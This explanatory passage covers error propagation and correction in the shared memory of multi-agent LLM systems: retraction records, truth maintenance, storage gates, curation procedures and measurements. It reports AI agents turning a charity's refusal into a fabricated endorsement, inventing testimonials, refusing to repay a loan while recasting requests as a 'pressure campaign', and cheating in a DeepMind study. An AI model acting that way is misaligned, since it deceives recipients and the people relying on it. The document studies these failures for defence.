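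MemGuard stores facts, events and rules separately and compares a new entry only with others of its type. It got up to 71.5% of updates right. What it extracted from conversations was 89.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system. However, the earlier systems ran on GPT-4o, while MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In a test on GPT-4o with a fifth of the data, MemGuard was 74.5% accurate, so its lead may be closer to 13 points than 28.

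MemGuard's storage was better, but it answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for MemOS. Ha and colleagues tested memories of conversations, not teams of agents. In a team, an agent that reads a bad entry may have no access to the conversation it came from.

### A rejection becomes an endorsement

In the AI Village, a false claim grew with each retelling even though one agent had the truth in its notes. The agents were trying to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the request down.

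As Tekofsky describes it, Opus 4.1 understood its rejection, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which it called "social proof". The others, including Opus 4.1, repeated the phrase.

The claims then grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested its loading speed, although o3 had run that test. Sonnet later credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 first combined its own rejection with Sonnet's claim of social proof, and eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

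Tekofsky checked Opus 4.1's notes and found both the rejection and the "social proof". The program included these notes in every prompt, so Opus had the correct information. In the terms of Ha and colleagues, Sonnet's inference led to an error of writing, and Opus made an error of composition. Tekofsky compares this to doublethink, and found no statement in the agents' reasoning that they intended to lie. The false version was more useful in a promotional email, and this may have influenced which note Opus used.

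Memory can't fully explain the false claims, because the agents later made more of them in emails promoting a puzzle game, with no misleading note to prompt them. Most of the agents started out accurate, but after five to ten emails they began to invent users and testimonials. But the earlier note about Heifer gave several agents the same claim to embellish, so their emails appeared to confirm one another.

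The damage was limited because the agents had also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen of the about 300 emails in the two campaigns reached anyone. An agent could have exposed the claim by rereading Heifer's replies, but the phrase "social proof" gave it no reason to check them.

### One label in several memories

In August 2026, a shared interpretation may have led a Village agent to doubt its own messages. The account comes from a single outside observer, the blogger floomf2653, who pieced it together from the project's recordings for *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. The blogger was replying to a draft post in which three of the agents reported that somebody had impersonated Claude Opus 4.5.

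The dispute was about a loan. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the currency of the prediction market Manifold, and had to repay it by August 7. The blogger gives this sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6, about 1:55 pm | Somebody breaks into Opus 4.6's account and sends most of its mana away |
| 2:24 pm | A Manifold user asks that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 passes this on to the agents and to a second user. Opus 4.6 refuses, but Opus 4.5 doesn't tell the second user |
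| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2, whose assignment is the agents' well-being, warns the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 edits its notes, replacing an instruction to ignore spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
| August 7, 9:42 am | Opus 4.5 opens its chat with the second user, doesn't remember sending the messages there, and wonders whether somebody has hacked it |
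| 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 declares that it won't repay the lender even if somebody gives it the full amount |

According to floomf2653, the agents' memories by then contained a story in which the agents were resisting pressure to pay. A message from Opus 4.5 asking for payment didn't fit this story, so it looked like it came from an impostor. GLM-5.2 had been numbering instances of what it considered manipulation, and it accepted the apparent impersonation as another.

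The label "pressure campaign" affected how the agents read new evidence. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and dozens of users paid to urge Opus 4.6 to honour the loan. One sent 5,000 mana to help it do so. The agents at first treated these messages as part of the campaign, but their draft post described the same payments as a community spontaneously restoring the balance. The blogger thinks the users were applying pressure, but that much of it was neutral or well meant. A later reader couldn't recover that distinction from the label, but could judge each message if the memory recorded who wrote what.

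The timestamps are stronger evidence of the order of events than of their causes. Village agents start each session from condensed notes, so Opus 4.5 could have forgotten its messages even without GLM-5.2's involvement. The label plausibly explains why it suspected an intruder instead of a gap in its notes. The real break-in the day before also made another one easier to believe. Opus 4.5 could have tested its suspicion by looking up its own activity at 2:24 pm on August 6, when the recordings show it passing on the request.

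### A model of drift and repair

Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models how the share of false claims in a network changes over time. The model underlies a review procedure called Flaws of Others, in which agents look for faults in one another's answers and revise their own. It has four rates, each giving the chance that a claim changes in one step:

- Drift (*p*) turns a true claim false, for instance when a summary drops a qualification.
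- Self-repair (*q*) corrects a false claim without outside help.
- Fabrication (*λ*) replaces a true claim with an invented one.
- Outside detection (*d*) leads to the correction of a false claim that another agent or network has noticed.

Drift and fabrication add false claims, and the other two remove them. With one outside checker, the false share settles where the two flows are equal:

false share = (*p* + *λ*) / (*p* + *λ* + *q* + *d*).

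In Gutiérrez's example, *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.05 and *λ* is 0.055, which makes 60% of claims false when nobody outside checks them. With detection at 0.19, the paper gives a false share of 29%, using a separate version of the model. The formula above gives 24% for the same rates. Gutiérrez chose the rates to illustrate the model and didn't measure them, so these percentages aren't estimates for real agents.

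A simplified model treats each note as either true or false and leaves out fabrication. If a true note has a 0.02 chance of becoming false in each step, and a false one has a 0.03 chance of being repaired, the false share settles at 0.02/0.05, or 40%. At that point, in a store of 1,000 notes, 12 of the 600 true notes become false in each step and agents repair 12 of the 400 false ones. If outside detection adds 0.10 to the chance of repair, the false share settles at 0.02/0.15, or about 13%. The table shows how the share changes in a store that starts with 5% of its notes false.

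| Steps | False notes without outside detection | False notes with detection at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 12% |
| 50 | 37% | 13% |
| Long run | 40% | 13% |

The store becomes less accurate in both columns because it started out more accurate than the rates can sustain. Detection slows the decline and shortens the average life of a false note from about 33 steps to 8. But if the outside checks stop, the share of false notes climbs back towards 40%. A single thorough clean-up therefore helps only temporarily, and a publisher has to keep checking a shared memory for as long as it is in use.

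### When copies of a claim are linked

The simplification assumes that each note can become false without affecting the others. In a shared memory, however, ten notes may all derive from one summary, and if that summary is wrong, all ten are wrong. An average of 13% could then mean that a few facts are wrong in every copy and the rest are right in every copy. Comparing notes with each other would not reveal the errors, because the copies agree.

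Gutiérrez also assumes that checkers detect errors independently, so each additional checker adds *d* to the correction rate. On this assumption, nine agents that check one another are enough to keep the false share below 5% in the paper's example. If all nine consult the same contaminated notes, however, the eighth and ninth may add almost nothing to the correction rate.

Another assumption is that the chance of detecting a false claim doesn't depend on how long it has been there. But an older claim can be harder to detect because it has had more time to spread into other documents, which then seem to confirm it, as happened with Heifer's supposed endorsement. It can also be easier to detect if agents use it often, because a careful reader then has more chances to notice it.

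Linked copies can undo repairs as well. Suppose that in each step, a true note has an additional chance of 0.10 times the current false share of being overwritten with the false version. If *x* is the false share, the flows balance when

(1 − *x*)(0.02 + 0.10*x*) = 0.13*x*,

which gives about 26%, twice the share without overwriting. The rate of 0.10 is invented, and true copies could overwrite false ones too. The calculation assumes that the false version has the advantage, as it might if a summary has made it the more confident of the two.

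Finally, in the model, agents always correct the false entries they detect, but in practice an agent may notice a false entry and be unable to change it. In Google DeepMind's 2026 case study of 100 mathematics agents, described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, invalid results spread through a shared library. About a quarter of the agents challenged these results, but Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents had no built-in way to dispute or remove an entry.

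## How to keep a corrected claim from returning

Suppose a person notices the error in the second explainer, and the author agent changes "linearly" to "quadratically" in the published text. The false claim remains in three other places. The shared store still has the line "Attention is linear in recent implementations", one agent's private notes summarise the explainer as "attention = linear", and the project folder contains an older draft. A month later, a new session has to add a section on image models. It opens the older draft by mistake and finds the same claim in the shared store. Because nothing it has read mentions a correction, it publishes an update that restores the error.

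### Why deletion isn't enough

Deleting the shared note would leave the other two copies. If a clean-up has a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of removing all three. With ten copies, the chance of removing them all is 35%. Paraphrases are especially easy to miss, since a search for "linear" won't find "doubling the text doubles the work".

Deletion also removes any sign that somebody checked the claim. The forum post that caused the error is still online, so the next agent to read it can write the same note again, and nothing in the store will contradict it.

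A model may also make the same error without any note. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Reflection* by selecting retail customer-service tasks in which an agent retrieved a stored lesson that human annotators had confirmed was wrong. The agent then did the same tasks with the wrong lesson, without it, and with a corrected version, for 60 runs each.

| What the agent retrieved | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that completed the task |
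|---|---|---|
| The wrong lesson | 50% | 40% |
| Nothing in its place | 30% | 55% |
| The corrected lesson | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson helped, but the agent still made the error in 18 of 60 runs. With the corrected lesson, it made the error in 12. The difference could be chance, especially as some of the 60 runs may repeat the same task. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the model tends to make this error even without the lesson and a correction counteracts the tendency.

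### What a retraction record contains

A retraction record is a stored note that marks a claim as false, with the reason and the correct version. The table shows one for the explainer.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| False claim | The computation of standard attention grows linearly with the length of the text |
| Correction | It grows quadratically. Some variants of attention do grow linearly, and some implementations of the standard form need only linear memory |
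| Evidence | Four tokens need 16 comparisons and eight tokens need 64 |
| Date | The day of the correction, with the name of whoever made it |
| Derived from the claim | The shared note, the private summary, the older draft, the second explainer, and the work-log entry "growth rate verified against team notes" |

The record has to include the false claim so that a program can recognise it when it comes back. It also has to state the correction's limits, because a later agent might otherwise "correct" a true sentence about a linear variant. Including the evidence lets that agent repeat the count instead of trusting the record, and including the date shows which documents are older than the correction.

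Repeating the false claim in a retraction is risky because an agent that condenses "Retracted: attention is linear" may drop the first word. The correct statement should come first, and the program should keep retraction records out of the notes that agents condense. A blunt label also helps, since the agents in Kwon's experiment almost never acted on a claim marked "recorded but never verified".

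### Truth maintenance systems

The list of derived statements is an old idea in artificial intelligence. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Each belief has one or more justifications, and the program labels it "in" (accepted) if at least one of them is valid and "out" otherwise. A typical justification consists of two lists of beliefs, and it is valid if every belief on the first list is in and every belief on the second is out. The second list lets a program keep an assumption until it has a reason to drop it.

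The beliefs behind the second explainer would look like this:

| Belief | Accepted if | Before the count | After the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A forum post describes attention as linear | Observed | In | In |
| B. A count shows quadratic growth | Observed | Out | In |
| C. Attention is linear | A is in and B is out | In | Out |
| D. Doubling the text doubles the work | C is in | In | Out |
| E. Long texts take more work than short ones | C is in, or B is in | In | In |

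When an agent counts the comparisons, B comes in. C then loses its only valid justification and goes out, and so does D. Nobody has to search for D, because its justification names C. E also relied on C, but it stays in because the count supports it too. Deleting everything derived from C would have removed E, which is true.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support, such as that between the shared note and the finished explainer. If two beliefs are justified only by each other, the system labels both "out" because the chain of reasons never reaches an observation or a premise.

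A belief that is out stays on file with its justifications, so a mistaken retraction is easy to undo. If somebody found a mistake in the count and withdrew B, the system would restore C and D without new research.

The method needs complete justifications, which Doyle could get because the program doing the reasoning recorded its reasons in a fixed format. Language models write prose instead, and an agent may use the shared note without citing it, or cite a source it didn't use. If the explainer's log doesn't mention the note, a retraction of the note will never reach the explainer. Somebody must also decide whether a forum post is reliable, because the system only works out what follows from that decision.

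### Checking a claim before storing it

The fewer false claims enter memory, the fewer retractions anyone has to make. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a check that runs each time an agent wants to store a fact. The program asks a language model *K* times how strongly the source passage supports the fact, on a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It stores the fact only if the average reaches a threshold *τ*:

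(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K* ≥ *τ*.

Zhang and Li recommend five questions and a threshold of 0.7. To test the gate, they took true facts from two collections of real conversations and changed one detail in each to create a false twin. For example, a woman who had moved from Sweden moved from Germany instead. Half of the candidate facts were therefore false. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model:

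| | LoCoMo-Contam (50 pairs) | MSC-Contam (41 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| False share of stored facts, without the gate | 50% | 50% |
| False share of stored facts, with the gate | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Relative reduction | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| True facts stored | 58% | 93% |
| False facts stored | 30% | 54% |

The last row is calculated from the others. On the first collection, the gate blocked most of the false facts but also 42% of the true ones. On the second, it let through more than half of the false facts.

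Zhang and Li attribute this loss to facts that are only implied in a conversation or spread over many turns, since the gate requires explicit support. That may not be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Li had put the true facts into memory before the test, so the gate could in principle have looked them up.

A real store is unlikely to start out half false. In the usual example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, a gate with the first collection's rates would store 15 false claims and 551 true ones. The false share would fall from 5% to 2.7%, but the gate would reject 399 true claims, so moving rejected claims to a separate "unconfirmed" file would be better than discarding them. A stronger model also helps. With Llama-3.3-70B, the false share on the first collection fell to 19.0%, and the gate stored 68% of the true facts.

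The gate can't catch an error the model makes consistently. Averaging its answers removes random variation, but a model that has wrongly learned that attention is linear can give the same wrong answer five times. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a model may keep approving a plausible falsehood. In their test on short synthetic passages, asking the model ten times instead of once raised precision by no more than two points, so nearly all the benefit came from comparing the fact with its source.

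In the attention example, the source is the forum post, which does describe attention as linear, so a gate that compares the claim with the post would probably store it. The gate might catch the later step, in which an agent dropped "probably" and "Unchecked" and stated the claim as fact, if the program still had the original note for comparison.

The gate could even reject a correction. In the conversation tests, it searched the agent's own memory for supporting evidence. If that memory contains only the false line about attention, which says "linearly", a correction to "quadratically" contradicts the evidence. A correction should therefore be checked against an outside source or a calculation.

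### Separating the work from the lesson

The wrong lessons in the customer-service experiment are cases of what Zhu and colleagues call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes an error, justifies it afterwards and stores the justification as advice. In their example, the rules forbid using a travel certificate to pay for a reservation change. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

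One remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work among three models. Two of them each do the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four records and proposes lessons. The first two then review every lesson separately, and the system stores only those that both approve. The table compares this rule with weaker ones on the same pool of proposed lessons.

| Rule for storing a lesson | Stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons blocked |
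|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer B approves | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Both approve | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

Reviewer A missed 40% of the wrong lessons and B missed 32%. If their misses were independent, about 13% (0.40 × 0.32) would get past both reviewers, and 12% did. They did much better than the pairs of reviewers in Song's experiments, who tended to miss the same errors, possibly because they could check each lesson against four records of the work instead of a single draft. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in the pool, so the result could also be luck.

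Human annotators found the trap in 5% of the lessons stored by this method, compared with 22% when a single agent reflected on its own work. Building the memory took 85% more tokens. The procedure still has a weak point, because the reviewers judge lessons from tasks they did themselves and nobody tests the lessons before storing them. If one agent had counted comparisons and the other had read the forum post, the third would see the conflict, but if both had read the post, all three might agree on "linear".

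*RSIAgent* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the agent that did the task reviews the entire memory before an update takes effect. Its instructions emphasise correcting old advice as well as adding new lessons, which gives the agent a chance to find other copies of a claim it has just corrected. However, the agent reviews the memory in the same session as the work, so it does not check the claims from an independent context.

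### Replacing old versions

When the old version of a claim is already in memory, the system has to replace it and track anything derived from it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested both functions on MemClaw, a live memory service they built, but didn't compare it with any other service.

Agents can store a fact in MemClaw as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "standard attention", "growth of computation" and "linear". If the relation allows only one value and an agent later stores a different one, MemClaw marks the older entry as outdated and links the two entries.

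The researchers submitted 200 pairs of contradictory statements. Both statements entered the store in only 90 pairs, and in all 90 the service marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. In the other 110 pairs, a filter for near-duplicates rejected at least one statement before the service could check for a contradiction. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 statements.

This is a serious problem for corrections, which often look like duplicates. For example, "attention grows linearly" differs from "attention grows quadratically" by only one word. The test statements were rather repetitive, so the filter may reject fewer statements in ordinary use. Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction check first, or making the filter more lenient for facts stored in the structured form.

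Even when replacement works, it doesn't establish which statement is true. In all 90 pairs, the newer statement replaced the older one. By the same rule, if a session restored "linear" a month later, the correction would be marked as outdated. A retraction record should therefore outrank a newer entry unless that entry comes with new evidence.

To test provenance tracking, the test program wrote 50 chains of four entries, each naming the entry it came from. The service reconstructed all 50 chains with the correct writers, at about 0.3 seconds per step. The test program supplied the links, so the result is evidence that the service preserves them, but it doesn't show whether agents will remember to record them. The test followed each chain backwards, from the last entry to the first. Retracting a false note requires following the links forwards to everything built on it, so the store needs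 an index of which entries cite which.

Replacement also hides the disagreement. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared a memory that returned one winning fact with one that gave debating agents all the conflicting versions in ranked order. Seeing the conflict raised the agents' F1 by 0.340, on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 planted items, at equal cost. This supports showing an agent the retracted claim alongside its correction, so that it recognises the claim when it sees the forum post again.

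*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) takes the opposite approach and hides memories from the previous round that may be wrong, because they can mislead agents whose reasoning was correct. This works if the system identifies the right entries, but if it hides the correction by mistake, the agents see only the false claim.

### Deciding as a group

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a procedure for settling disagreements between agents about whether a stored claim is false. Each entry is in one of six states: proposed, under review, active, disputed, superseded or retracted. To challenge an active entry, an agent with a good record files a dispute giving its reason and evidence. A new panel, which excludes the original reviewers, then reviews the entry. Retracting it takes more reviewers and a higher score than accepting it did. Votes count for more if the voter has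 a good record, and they stay hidden until voting closes.

Johnson tested part of this procedure in a simulation with 100 simple programs instead of language models. Some programs voted honestly, while others approved everything, followed the most reputable voter or tried to manipulate the result. The table shows the share of accepted entries that met the quality standard.

| | 40% honest voters | 25% honest voters |
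|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Johnson's procedure | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| The same, with votes visible | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Hiding the votes mattered most and takes very little work. But the honest programs voted according to each entry's true quality, so they couldn't share a misconception, which is the main danger with language models. The limits on disputes were never triggered. When Johnson replayed human ratings from Community Notes, the procedure matched Community Notes' decisions 98.9% of the time and a simple majority matched them 99.1% of the time, so the procedure's extra steps didn't improve agreement.

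By default, the procedure accepts a new entry if nobody objects within a few hours, a step the simulation left out. This default saves a lot of reviewing, but a lack of objections is weak evidence about the growth rate of attention if no agent counted the comparisons.

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EquiMem*, try to avoid relying on models' judgments, which they argue can fail in the same ways as the agents under review. Their method assumes no agent is honest. It calculates a score for each update to a shared memory from the searches agents have already made and the paths they followed through the memory. They report that it outperforms existing safeguards, withstands dishonest agents and adds very little computation. This removes one source of shared error, but the evidence still comes from the memory itself. If most entries on attention derive from the forum post, a correction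 may look inconsistent with the rest.

### Why agents ignore stored corrections

An agent can have a correction in its memory and still not act on it. In the customer-service experiment, the agent repeated the error in a fifth of the runs even with the corrected lesson in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that agents may ignore or misinterpret condensed lessons.

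*Improve your memory!* (AI Digest, 2026) describes how an operator asked the agents in the AI Village to spend 25 May 2026 improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" after noticing that it had sent duplicate feedback to its peers during the week of making videos. Its memory had contained a rule to look for its own earlier messages first, but it hadn't followed the rule.

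GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages and requires the agent to fill in a four-part note before sending anything. Opus 4.7 put seven essential rules in a file to read at the start of every session, and moved the stories behind them to a second file. It also wrote tests to check whether it could retrieve its own notes, and the tests found defects.

AI Digest's account, again a model-written summary, doesn't measure whether the scripts prevented any mistakes. The agents couldn't change the program that ran them, so they still had to remember to use their scripts. A publisher can avoid this by building the check into the publication gate, so that it runs automatically on every draft.

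For the attention explainer, the gate would compare each draft with the retraction records. The program could run a broad search for sentences on the same subject and have a reviewer agent compare each one with the record. A search for the word "linear" would flag true sentences about the variants and miss restatements such as "doubling the text doubles the work". Few sentences in a draft will resemble a retracted claim, so the reviewer should have little to check. The same check should run when an agent writes to shared memory, because the false note can return there first.

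### When the correction is wrong

A mistaken retraction does more damage when the system enforces retractions more reliably. Suppose the reviewer agent that confused computation with memory persuades the author agent that attention scales linearly. If the system stores a retraction of the claim that attention scales quadratically, the gate will block that true claim in every later explainer.

Retraction records could often be mistaken. In "When the reviewer is wrong", an author agent with fairly good judgment accepted an average of 2.25 sound objections and 1.9 false ones per 100 claims. If every accepted objection produced a retraction record, about 46% of the records would be mistaken. A retraction should therefore require stronger evidence than a change to one text, such as a calculation another agent has repeated or a passage it has looked up. Without such evidence, the system can mark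 the stored claim as disputed and show both versions.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. They suit claims about things that change, such as which implementation of attention is fastest. They add little to a claim about the growth rate of standard attention, which follows from its definition. When a record expires, the system should have somebody recheck it rather than delete it, because deletion would let the false claim back in. A record should also expire early if its evidence changes, for instance when somebody replaces the log it relies on.

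Reopening a case should depend on new evidence, such as a flaw in the count, and not on another copy of the forum post. Johnson's rules let an agent resubmit a retracted claim a limited number of times, after a waiting period, if it has new evidence or has substantially revised the claim. These limits prevent endless disputes, but the waiting period also prolongs a mistaken retraction. An agent that can point to an error in the original evidence should be able to skip the wait.

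The right to retract a claim needs stricter limits than the right to dispute one. Every agent should at least be able to mark a claim as disputed, which the mathematics agents at Google DeepMind had no built-in way to do. Johnson reserves disputes for agents with a good record, which discourages harassment but would exclude a new agent that has just opened the right source. Retracting a claim should require a second agent that neither wrote nor disputed it. If the claim could harm readers, retraction should require a person. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes a system in which human experts fact-check everything an agent has learned before the memory goes into use. The system then freezes the memory, so later corrections can't be added.

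### Measuring how often claims return

The reintroduction rate is the share of opportunities in which a corrected claim comes back as if it were true. An opportunity is a later task in which the claim could plausibly come up, such as a new explainer that discusses the cost of attention:

reintroduction rate = tasks in which the corrected claim returns / tasks in which it could return.

Suppose a publisher corrects 20 claims, and each could return in any of ten tasks. If the false versions appear in 10 of the 200 tasks, the rate is 5%. Even this low rate gives a claim about a 40% chance of returning at least once in ten tasks, if the tasks are independent, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

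The publisher should also run the same tasks with the agent's memory empty, because a model can produce the error from what it learned in training. If the claim appears in 5% of runs with memory and 3% of runs without it, better memory management can only remove the two-point difference. Reducing the remaining 3% requires showing the agent a record of the retraction before it writes.

None of these studies measures the reintroduction rate. Zhu and colleagues come closest with their figures of 50%, 30% and 20%, but they chose cases in which the agent had retrieved a wrong lesson, and they changed that lesson by hand. They did not have to find other copies, and the memory was frozen, so no later session could write the error back. Margalit and colleagues looked for facts with two active versions after a replacement and found none in 200 cases, but they checked soon afterward. The update test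 by Ha and colleagues in the previous section counts corrections that a memory system failed to make, but not those it made and later lost.

To test what keeps a corrected claim from returning, researchers could put one false claim in a shared note, a private summary and an old draft, correct only the published text, and give new sessions related tasks over several weeks. Some groups of agents would delete the shared note, others would add a retraction record, and others would add both the record and a gate that enforces it. The researchers would also have to count the true claims each system blocked, because a gate could keep the false claim out by blocking every sentence on its topic.
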